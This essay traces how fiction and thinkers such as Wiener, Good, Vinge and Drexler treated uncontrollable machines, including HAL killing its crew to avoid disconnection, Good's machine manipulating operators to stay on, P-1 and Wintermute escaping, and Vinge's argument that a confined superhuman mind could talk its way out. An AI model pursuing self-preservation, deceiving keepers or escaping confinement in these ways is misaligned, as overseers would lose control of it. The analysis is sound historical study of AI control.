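In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a sorcerer goes out and leaves his lazy apprentice to fetch water. The boy remembers enough of a spell to make a broom do it for him, but not the words that stop it. The broom keeps fetching water, and the boy is close to drowning when the sorcerer returns. Wiener uses the poem mainly to illustrate delay. He points out that a book containing the right words might not have saved the boy, since he could have drowned while looking them up.

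In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, the harm comes from the goal itself. A sergeant-major brings home from India a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes. A friend takes it and wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the friend's son works comes to say that the machinery has killed him and that the company is offering the family £200. The parents use the second wish to ask for their son back, and when something knocks at the door in the night, they use the third to send it away.

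The moral Wiener drew in 1960, now one of his best-known sentences, was that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt need to know beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In *God and Golem, Inc.* he says that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and that learning machines will probably be just as literal.

The monkey's paw is a weaker example of literal wish-granting than Wiener suggests. In his own retelling, a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate, so the spell may have been meant to punish the family. A paw that only granted wishes literally would have been as likely to supply the money through a forgotten legacy as through a fatal accident. That indifference is alarming enough, but it is different from killing the son on purpose.

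Wiener's third tale, from the *Arabian Nights*, is a poor example of literal-minded magic, though he lists it as one with the others in 1960. A fisherman pulls up a jar sealed by King Solomon, breaks the seal, and releases a genie who has sworn to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman has made no wish, and the genie is hostile. He once meant to reward his rescuer, but changed his mind during the ages he spent in the jar. In 1964 Wiener tells the ending, in which the fisherman appeals to the genie's vanity, asks him to show how so large a being could fit into so small a jar, and claps the lid back on. The tale involves confinement, escape and recapture, but Wiener took no lesson about confinement from it.

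Such tales are a poor record of experience, although Wiener calls them part of "the accumulated common sense of humanity" in the 1964 book. People do not retell stories in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it without incident, so the number of wishes that end badly in literature does not show how often badly stated goals cause harm. Wiener's argument does not depend on magic, only on an incomplete statement of what people want and a process that they cannot stop in time. Readers can recognise both in the bottle factory.

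### God and Golem, Inc.

The golem of Wiener's title is the clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague is said to have brought to life, and Wiener calls the machine its modern counterpart. He is more interested in the people who want such servants than in the possibility that the servants will revolt. He describes a "gadget worshiper" who admires machines because they never answer back and he can blame them for his decisions. In this passage, Wiener uses Čapek's *R.U.R.* as a picture of the ideal subordinate. He compares the wish to avoid responsibility to the custom of giving a firing squad some blank cartridges, and he expects the official who starts a nuclear war to comfort himself in the same way.

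The book also improves the argument about feedback. When people pursue a goal themselves, they compare each stage with what they had hoped for and turn back if they dislike it. They lose that chance if a machine does its own correcting and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He adds that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless somebody designs it to, and the designer would then have to foresee every step instead of dealing with difficulties as they came up.

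Wiener considers one popular remedy, the failsafe device. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down can design it to empty itself instead of exploding. Wiener approves of this for dangers that people already understand, but it is of little value against a danger nobody has recognised, because the engineer doesn't know which failure to make harmless.

Wiener's remedy is to keep a person in the process as a critic. A translating machine, for example, could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert linguist choose among them. In medicine, a machine should only pick out the relevant signs and leave a doctor to complete the diagnosis. This works where experts exist, but nobody is qualified to be the critic in Wiener's most dangerous case, nuclear war, because no general has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

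### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who later advised on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, developed his forecast over three papers and did not cite fiction until late in the series.

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the text of a lecture Good gave to IBM in December 1958. Most of it concerns perceptrons, early artificial neural networks that learned to tell shapes apart. Near the end, Good supposes that somebody has built a good enough machine, perhaps for 100 million dollars. Its owners can have it design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and that the result may be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He says the important thing will be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

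He also worried about the speed of the change. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no good machines to many superb ones. He therefore welcomed efforts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

Good's 1959 paper mentions no fiction, and its vocabulary suggests a source in nuclear physics. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog in 2012, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann as saying in 1949 that machines which build machines have a "critical size", above which the process can become "explosive". Good also knew Turing's 1950 article on whether machines can think, which compares minds to atomic piles above and below critical size. All three men were writing within fifteen years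 of Hiroshima, when the chain reaction was a familiar image, and it is a more likely source of Good's "explosion" than any novel.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how a project might reach that point. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could match a human baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good cautioned that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he proposed letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger.

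This paper is the most cheerful of the three. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under the United Nations, because several might conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He wrote, "Oracles of the world unite!" He did not explain why people should welcome an agreement the machines had reached between themselves.

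The version that everyone quotes came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argues as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
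4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are sound, because the definition already contains the conclusion about design. The fourth needs the unstated premise that improvements keep coming and do not shrink too fast. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last. After fifty generations, the machines are about 117 times as good as the first. If instead each gain is half the size of the one before, so that the second generation adds 5 per cent and the third 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations there are. Every machine in this second series still designs a better one, as the third step requires, but there is no explosion. Good had considered a ceiling in 1962 and judged it "odds on" that none existed, but by writing "unquestionably"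 he presented that opinion as certain.

Good also had to show that somebody would build the first machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomic, but thought that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. To estimate its value, he took another writer's figure for what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, at least 100,000 million pounds, and multiplied it by a million. He called the result a "megakeynes" but noted that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant.

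Good concluded, in his most famous sentence, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last thing people ever had to invent, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd, because a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already largely under control, and one that is not docile has no reason to explain. In 1959 Good had asked designers to give machines the right aim, which they could at least try to do, but in 1965 he made safety depend on the character of the machine once it existed.

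Writers who quote Good's sentence often leave out the condition that the machine be docile, as Gizmodo has pointed out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also omits it in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, although MIRI is best known for warning that such a machine might not be docile. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and replied that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

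Immediately after stating the condition, Good calls it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and adds that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He then mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers, as he had in 1962, that the machine could improve itself gradually.

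The selfish machine appears in both papers, but Good connects it with fiction only in the second. The papers do not show whether he had read the story before 1962 or thought of the problem himself and came across the story afterwards. For the intelligence explosion he cites only his own work, a 1951 book review and the papers of 1959 and 1962. The evidence suggests only that Good knew science fiction writers had been discussing the control of superior machines when most scientists had not, and that he gave them credit for it. Wiener was an exception, having discussed the danger in *Science* only five years before.

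Good is also the only one of the three whose predictions had dates early enough to be checked within a lifetime. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and the end of 1988. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century, but none did. His guess about its design was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, though he also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect its neurons.

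In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, Good returned to the remedy Turing had mentioned in passing on the radio. Some people proposed keeping control of the power supply, he wrote, but the machine could recommend who its operators should be. It could suggest paying them well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good's machine stays on by giving advice that people find reasonable, until nobody is left who would turn it off.

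## 1964 to 1984: scientists advise writers, and fictional machines reach the networks

Turing and Good both considered cutting the power to a thinking machine, and both pictured a machine that stood in one place. Over the next twenty years, fiction writers made their machines harder to switch off by linking computers through telephone lines and satellites. In 1977, a novelist imagined a program that escaped from a university's computer and ran on other people's. Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, advised Stanley Kubrick on a film. Two engineers took the name of a new kind of program from a novel, and another film led an American president to question his top general about computer security.

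### Machines that join together

*Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) discusses an earlier, very short version of the idea, Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954). Engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets and ask whether there is a God, and the machine replies that there is now. When a frightened engineer leaps for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

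Arthur C. Clarke used a more familiar network in "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964). Every telephone in the world rings at the same moment, and a group of telephone engineers work out why over lunch. Satellites have just linked all the world's exchanges into a network with more switches than a brain has nerve cells, and the network has become conscious. The ringing was its first cry, and like a baby it now wants to feed and play. It plays with whatever is connected to it, so computers malfunction everywhere. Nobody had tried to confine the network because nobody had expected it to want anything. An engineer suggests cutting off the satellites, but it is already too late.

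Clarke's threshold resembles the "critical size" that Good had proposed for a mechanical brain. Clarke may not have known Good's lecture, since people had compared brains to telephone exchanges for decades. The threshold is a poor mechanism, because switches connected at random would not think, however many there were.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because a computer cannot panic. The designers seal the computer, Colossus, inside a mountain with its own power supply so that enemies cannot tamper with it. The seal also keeps out its chief designer, Charles Forbin, who has made the same mistake as the inventor of Williamson's humanoids. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a line to it. The two machines exchange mathematics that nobody can follow, and the alarmed governments cut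 the line. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country, which forces the governments to restore the line.

The merged machine then rules the world. Its makers built it to prevent war, and it decides that governing people is the surest way to do so. Forbin notices early that Colossus is exceeding its design, but he can do nothing about it. When technicians secretly try to disarm the missiles, Colossus catches them.

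Good had imagined much the same union of an American and a Russian machine in 1962. No known evidence connects Jones with Good's paper, although the detail is unusual enough to suggest borrowing and the dates allow it. Jones may also have had the idea independently, since anyone who invented an American supercomputer during the Cold War would probably soon have thought of a Soviet one.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), three war computers, one of them Chinese, merge into AM, which kills everyone on earth except five people. *Manacle-Forged Minds*, Ower's 1974 study of computers in science fiction, explains that AM keeps them alive to take revenge on humanity for creating it. AM is plainly hostile, but Jones's machine is more useful to a forecaster because it does harm while pursuing an aim that most people share.

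### HAL's orders

Clarke wrote the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) while working with Kubrick on the film. A computer called HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery* for two waking astronauts, Bowman and Poole, and three more in hibernation. In the film, HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made an error. The two men shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him. HAL cannot hear them, but he reads their lips. He kills Poole and the three sleepers and locks Bowman out of the ship. Bowman forces his way back in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's higher functions one at a time.

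The film barely explains why HAL does this, but Ower traces the explanation in the novel. HAL's makers created him to provide accurate information, but officials then ordered him, for security reasons, to hide the real purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. At first he only has to keep quiet, but even that gives him a feeling like guilt. The feeling centers on the radio link with Earth, through which Mission Control constantly observes him, so he tries to break the link. He has to lie outright to do so, which he finds worse than silence, and he begins to hesitate when he speaks. Then Bowman threatens to disconnect him. Nobody has told HAL that disconnection is reversible, so he takes it for death and panics.

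HAL resembles Asimov's Speedy, the robot that ran in circles because two of its rules balanced each other. Like Speedy's rules, each of HAL's instructions is reasonable by itself. But HAL hides his trouble, which Speedy's circling made visible from a distance. HAL can also end his conflict, as Speedy could not, by killing the crew so that there is nobody left to deceive.

Critics disagree about how well HAL understands himself. Ower argues that HAL cannot see what is wrong with him because his designers let him check his calculations but not his emotions. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020, first published in the 1990s), the philosopher Daniel Dennett credits HAL with more self-knowledge, citing HAL's remark that he cannot shake off his suspicions about the mission. To say that, HAL must be able to notice his own thoughts. Dennett adds that a mind with beliefs about its own beliefs can deceive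 itself as well as other people. The two critics are partly describing different versions of HAL, since Ower relies on the novel's narrator and Dennett mostly on the film's dialogue.

HAL counts as a hostile machine because he kills out of fear, though his superiors' orders caused most of the trouble. Nothing confines him. He controls the ship the crew live in, and Bowman has to break into it.

### What the advisers contributed

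Several sources say that Good advised Kubrick, but none describes the advice in detail. According to *In Memoriam* (2009), from Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific issues. But Kubrick made the film in England and had shot most of the astronauts' scenes by the end of 1966, so advice in 1967 would have come late to shape HAL. The statement on a Virginia Tech archive blog that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good" is a guess. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, likewise infers from his 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines that he must have seemed the obvious man to ask.

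The novel supplies better evidence. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Clarke used Good's and Minsky's names to explain how HAL can think. In the story, the two men have shown how neural networks can replicate themselves, so engineers can grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. In reality, Good also expected thinking machines to be large neural networks. The two men's documented influence therefore concerns how HAL's mind was created, but not his revolt.

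In a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled more than forty years later that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, but eventually had artists draw the ship's displays by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be good but doubted that they would understand much of what they said, whereas HAL in the film both speaks well and understands.

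Minsky says in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that Kubrick "wouldn't tell me the plot", so he knew little about HAL except that the film had an intelligent machine in it. In *I created part of 2001*, he recalls learning enough about one scene to sketch the pod's mechanical hands on an envelope, and says Kubrick built them exactly as drawn. Others give Minsky more credit. Kruglinski (2007), in *Discover Interview*, lists HAL among the machines he influenced. David Stork, who edited a book about HAL, writes that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke did more to shape the film's vision of computing. Minsky's account is easier to believe, because people seldom play down their part in a famous film.

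Sloan Science and Film's *The Spark* reports that the film captivated Anders Sandberg as a teenager in Sweden and has informed his career, including his research at Oxford on threats to human survival. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, claims that HAL lies behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of a superhuman machine turning on people. But Wilks concedes that Bostrom mentions no science fiction in that passage, so the claim rests on resemblance. According to Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, HAL planted the idea of uncontrollable machines in the public's imagination. Audiences had met that idea in *R.U.R.* more than forty years earlier, so HAL at most made it more memorable.

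### Hogan's test in orbit

James P. Hogan was selling computers in England when *2001* prompted him to become a novelist. He admired its technical detail but disliked its mystical ending, and he complained until his colleagues told him to write something better, as he explained to Truesdale (1993) in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*. They bet that he would never get it published.

His novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) opens with the kind of accident Wiener warned about. People on the Moon ask a computer network to remove a ridge quickly. It bombards the ridge from a cargo launcher and nearly kills a survey team, because nobody has told it not to. A cleverer system might have the common sense to avoid such accidents, but it might also resist people who tried to switch it off. According to SFBook's review, the worry is that intelligence probably brings self-awareness, which probably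 brings a survival instinct, which could bring a wish to remove threats such as people. Each step is uncertain, so the characters decide to test whether this would happen.

The scientist Raymond Dyer remembers that researchers did dangerous biology on a space station because a leak on Earth would have been too risky. He proposes the same precaution for AI, as Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas* recounts. His team installs a system called Spartacus on a nearly finished orbital city, code-named Janus, and attacks the system with increasing force to see how it responds. If they lose control, they can shut it down or, as a last resort, destroy the station, according to the summary on Margins. Spartacus defends itself far better than they expected, and the fighting ends only when it realises that its opponents can think too.

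Hogan takes confinement more seriously than Čapek or Asimov did. His characters choose the site, plan the tests and prepare for failure. The experiment on Janus is still flawed because the team can only learn how Spartacus behaves under attack, and a machine that fights back might have been harmless if left alone.

Some unconfirmed accounts say Minsky also had a part in this novel. The contact between Minsky and Hogan that Truesdale describes was about *Realtime Interrupt*, a book about virtual reality that Hogan had just finished in 1993. When Minsky heard its central idea, he paced his living room and exclaimed, "By God, Hogan, this just might work!"

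### Tapeworms and worms

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) drew on academic futurism, and engineers later drew on the novel. Brunner acknowledged a large debt to *Future Shock* (1970), in which the futurist Alvin Toffler argued that people could not keep up with the pace of change. Brunner's hero is a fugitive who writes "tapeworms", programs that travel through a national computer network. His last tapeworm makes the secrets of the powerful public, and officials cannot kill it without destroying the network they use to govern. The tapeworm has no mind and does exactly what its author intended. Only the government loses control, which Brunner presents as a good outcome.

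Thomas J. Ryan gave such a program a mind in *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977). Gregory Burgess, a student at a Canadian university, writes a program to get into other computers, and designs it to seek more computing capacity and avoid discovery. He thinks he has got rid of it, but it has spread to other machines over telephone lines, and nobody notices until it contacts him years later. By then it can hold a conversation. Burgess never asked it to protect itself or deceive people, but doing so helps it grow and stay hidden. This explains P-1's behaviour better than a baby's playfulness or AM's hatred would. Ryan explains less convincingly how a persistent program becomes intelligent.

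Meanwhile, researchers at Xerox in Palo Alto, California, were making real programs that moved between machines. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes running them on a network of more than a hundred computers, many of them idle at night. A worm was a single computation spread over several machines. Its parts communicated with each other, and if one stopped responding, the others looked for an idle machine to run a replacement. A worm could not take over a computer that somebody was using, and it had no code for writing to a local disk. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on people's screens, and another served as an alarm clock by telephoning them.

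One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Each new part failed as soon as it started, so the worm remained incomplete and kept looking for more machines. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, and the researchers began to imagine a scene from Brunner's novel, with people running around the building after a worm that kept moving to other machines. But they had built in an emergency stop. They sent a message telling every worm on the network to halt, and the worms stopped, leaving "100 dead machines scattered around the building".

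Nobody was watching the worm overnight, so its makers intervened too late to prevent the damage, as Wiener had warned could happen. The worm was still much easier to stop than Brunner's, because its makers had prepared for losing control of it and it had no goal that being stopped would keep it from reaching. They later added a "worm watcher", a program that could restrict or shut down any worm that grew too large. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

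Brunner's novel gave worms their name, but it probably didn't inspire the first ones, as a popular account claims. Shoch and Hupp (1980) were already using the name in *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, where they thank a colleague for pointing out the book's relevance when they first experimented with such programs. They had also compared their idea to *The Blob*, a film about a creature that grows by absorbing whatever it meets. In the early 1970s, before Brunner's book appeared, a program called Creeper had moved itself between computers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. A later version copied itself, and a program called Reaper found and removed the copies.

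Shoch and Hupp recommend *The Adolescence of P-1* to their readers, which shows only that they knew of the novel. Fiction might have had more influence on their decision to include an emergency stop, which they attribute to an "ill-formed but very real concern" without saying where the concern came from.

### WarGames and the president

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the American air force gives a computer control of missile launches after many crews refuse to launch during a drill. The machine has learned strategy by playing simulated wars. A teenager looking for unreleased video games reaches it by telephone, gets in with a password that its designer left behind, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer, which cannot tell the game from reality, sets out to win. Its displays convince the generals that a Soviet attack has begun. They cannot unplug it, because the missile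 silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of headquarters and launch. The computer then plays noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it calls off the attack.

The computer closely resembles the nuclear war machine that Wiener described in 1960. It sits inside a mountain and never escapes, but the boy gains access to it from outside.

President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983 and kept thinking about it. On 8 June he described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen the film, and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* takes this account from *Dark Territory*, a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised to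 find out. A week later he told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think", according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Jerz (2016), *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*.

In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers. Kaplan traces the directive to the president's question. The film probably sped up the directive, but it was not the only cause, since security specialists had been warning about break-ins since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of RAND, had advised the film's writers, according to Kaplan, so his warning reached the president partly through the film.

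According to the *New York Times* article, Reagan asked whether somebody could break into the country's most sensitive computers. The directive dealt with that danger, from foreign spies, terrorists and criminals, but not with the film's other danger, that a machine in charge of missiles might pursue the wrong goal without any intruder's help.

### Neuromancer and The Terminator

Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) depicted a struggle for control inside a shared computer network. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) added laws against letting a machine become too clever. An international police force named after Turing watches every AI for signs that it is improving itself, and one character says each AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". Wintermute, an AI that belongs to a rich family, wants to merge with its counterpart, Neuromancer, because one of the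 family's founders built that desire into it.

Wintermute cannot remove its own restraints, so it recruits people to remove them. It rebuilds the shattered mind of a former soldier and uses him to hire a burnt-out hacker, then secures the hacker's cooperation with a cure and a threat. The Turing police notice and arrest the hacker, but Wintermute kills them. Gibson's machine escapes by working out what each person needs, so the barrier's strength matters less than the people who can open it. After the merger, ordinary life goes on much as before. The new mind is more interested in another of its kind, which it has detected near a distant star.

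Most of James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) is a chase, in which a killer robot from the future hunts the woman whose son will lead the human resistance. A soldier sent back to protect her describes the AI behind the war in only a few sentences. The military built Skynet, a defence computer that was connected to everything and trusted to run it all. It became intelligent, concluded that all people were a threat and decided their fate "in a microsecond". Skynet did not have to escape, because the military had already given it access to the weapons, and nobody had time to notice the danger.

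Later copies of *The Terminator* (1984) acknowledge the works of Harlan Ellison. His complaint concerned "Soldier", a 1964 television script about fighters from a future war who arrive in the present, rather than his story about AM. The film's backers settled with him, though Cameron denied drawing on his work. The well-known account of Skynet attacking because its operators panic and try to shut it down first appears in the 1991 sequel.

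## 1986 to 2014: could a superhuman machine be confined?

Most of the computers in stories of the 1960s and 1970s controlled something from the start, such as missiles or a spaceship, so nobody had a chance to confine them. James P. Hogan's characters isolated their machine, but only to fight it. From the 1980s a few scientists and philosophers discussed a more modest plan: confine a superhuman machine, ask it questions and use the answers. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that this could not work, and much of the later discussion has been about whether he was right.

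### Drexler's sealed laboratories

Writers usually credit the plan for confining superhuman machines to K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* reports that Drexler wanted to hold such machines by "rules or physical confinement" so that people could examine their results safely. Later writers on AI safety describe Drexler's position in much the same words.

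The sealed laboratories that Drexler proposes in *Engines of Creation* (1986) are for replicators, microscopic machines that copy themselves. Each would be the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Sensors and a diamond shell would surround the space, and any attempt to break through would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. People could then experiment with dangerous replicators, and the public would review a design before anyone used it outside.

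Drexler thought confining simple replicators would be easy because they "will have no intelligence, and they won't be designed to escape". He also meant the laboratory to let information out. This is harmless when the laboratory holds a replicator, but an intelligent machine's advice is also information, and it can do harm. The features that make the laboratories safe for replicators therefore do not make them safe for an intelligent machine. Drexler also warned that no fixed wall would stop "large-scale, organized malice".

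For AI, Drexler relied mainly on redundancy. A bridge that needs five cables is far safer if it has ten. He wanted each AI system to have many parts that criticise one another, and whole systems to "check and balance one another". He expected such machines to be trustworthy "at least by human standards", partly because a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person has more time for second thoughts. But as he says, spare cables help only if they fail independently. Machines built by the same methods may share a fault. They may also cooperate, as the American and Soviet computers do in D. F. Jones's *Colossus*.

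### Vinge's locked house

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and presented his paper at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the world would fail at that point.

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

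The argument needs five premises, and Vinge leaves some of them unstated:

1. The machine thinks about a million times faster than its keepers.
2. It wants to get out, or wants something it can only get outside.
3. The keepers let it send them messages, since it would otherwise be useless.
4. Given enough time, it can find a message that will lead to its release.
5. The keepers will act on that message before they understand its effects.

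A machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers could do about 114 years of thinking during their one-hour lunch. If it needed five years of thinking to work out its advice, they would wait just over two and a half minutes.

Vinge does not say where he got the figure of a million, but it appears in Drexler's book, which he cites in the same passage. Drexler had compared nerves, which carry signals at under a hundred metres a second, with electronic circuits, which carry them about a million times faster. He imagined a machine the size of a coffee mug, cooled by three tons of water a minute, that did "the work of centuries" in an hour. The shared round number is weak evidence of borrowing on its own, but together with the citation it suggests that Vinge used Drexler's own estimate to argue against him. The estimate is about hardware, and fast signals do not guarantee fast thinking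 if each thought takes many steps.

Vinge gives the machine a wish to leave by asking readers to "Imagine yourself" locked in a house. A person in that position wants to get out, but a chess program has no desire to leave the computer it runs on. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) returned to the subject because early discussions had no advanced AI systems to study and had extrapolated from human thinking. Vinge's house is a clear example of this. Other researchers later argued that a machine might want to get out for reasons quite unlike a prisoner's. Such reasons would support Vinge's premise, but his own paper gives none.

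### A fast mind with little to go on

The most serious objection to Vinge is that thinking time cannot replace facts. If a keeper takes thirty seconds to type a question, the machine waits 347 days of its own time. If the keeper sends one short message a minute for twenty minutes, the machine receives twenty messages in 38 years.

A prisoner who hears one sentence every two years has plenty of time to think but little information. Extra time helps with a problem when all the facts are already available, such as a chess position. The prisoner cannot work out just by thinking longer whether a guard is tired or whether there is a second lock on the door. He may devise a thousand theories about his guards that all fit the same twenty sentences. To choose between them, he has to say something and wait for the guards to react at their own speed.

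Drexler had considered a similar difficulty, the need for experiments, but he thought it would slow AI engineers less than people expected because they could use molecular machinery to run a million experiments at once. A machine in Vinge's house has no such equipment, so Drexler's answer doesn't help Vinge's argument.

Vinge partly concedes the point. He doubts that running a dog's mind at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of the dog's life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Although his locked-house argument relies only on speed, he calls merely fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and believes that a better kind of mind, which he finds hard to describe, would matter more.

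The objection also has limits, because keepers who want a new medicine must give the machine a medical library, which people wrote and which is largely about people. The makers of present-day language models give them much more, pretraining them on a huge amount of human writing. Such a machine would know a lot about people in general, though little about its own keepers, and it might need only one of its messages to succeed. So Vinge is wrong to treat speed as nearly sufficient, but his conclusion could still be right for a machine that knows a lot.

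The keepers would also have to check what the machine produces. If it runs a million times faster than they do and writes one page in each hour of its own time, it would produce a million pages in one of their hours. Somebody who read a page every two minutes, forty hours a week, would finish them in about sixteen years. The keepers could ask for a single page instead, but that page may rest on reasoning they have no time to follow. They can test some answers without following the reasoning. If the machine suggests a combination for a safe, for example, they can try it. A plan for running the economy would be harder to test, and the keepers would be tempted to trust it.

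### Competition

Vinge counts rules inside the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as another form of confinement. He argues that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous kind. He thinks competition would undermine bans too, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

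This is a better argument than the locked-house argument because it does not depend on the machine being very fast or trying to escape. It also applies to confinement, since a company whose staff read every answer before acting on it may lose business to a rival that lets its machine run the factory directly.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that safety always means giving up something buyers care about. Brakes make a car more useful because a driver who can stop can drive faster, and airlines lose customers after crashes. But customers mostly punish a product for harm that reaches them soon. They would keep buying a machine that served its owners well for ten years and harmed everybody in the eleventh. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken safeguards against delayed harm or harm to strangers, which is what worried Vinge.

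Drexler agreed that a ban in one country would only let others take the lead. He thought only an immensely powerful world state could stop AI research altogether, and the prospect of such a state horrified him. He proposed that the democracies, which were then ahead, keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution". Yet he also wrote that with advanced AI a lag of a single day could be fatal, which makes it hard to see how any country could feel comfortable in such a race.

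### Vinge's two careers

Vinge had been writing fiction about enhanced minds since the 1960s. In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain escapes from a secret laboratory. Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the word "singularity" in his special sense in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

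In Vinge's novella *True Names*, a group of hackers faces an opponent called the Mailman, who answers only after long delays. The heroine eventually concludes that it is a leftover government security program, too slow to converse at human speed. The 1993 paper cites *True Names* for the possibility of an artificial being that is "literally slow". So Vinge had already thought about minds running at very different speeds, but in the story the machine is the slow one and the delay helps to disguise it.

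Marvin Minsky, who had advised Stanley Kubrick, wrote an afterword for a 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, comparing the hackers' spells to conscious thought, which steers brain processes that nobody is aware of. Two years later he wrote the foreword to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, where he called it curious that science fiction writers had been the most successful forecasters of technology. He also chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky therefore had ties to both Vinge and Drexler, but the afterword and foreword do not show that he influenced their views on confinement.

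*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), published a year before the NASA paper, opens with a failed confinement. Researchers at a remote laboratory find an archive billions of years old and follow its instructions for building machines, taking precautions they think are adequate. They wake a hostile mind, and it outgrows them before most of them realise. The narrator says that for this mind each hour is longer than all the time before it, which is much the same idea as the locked house.

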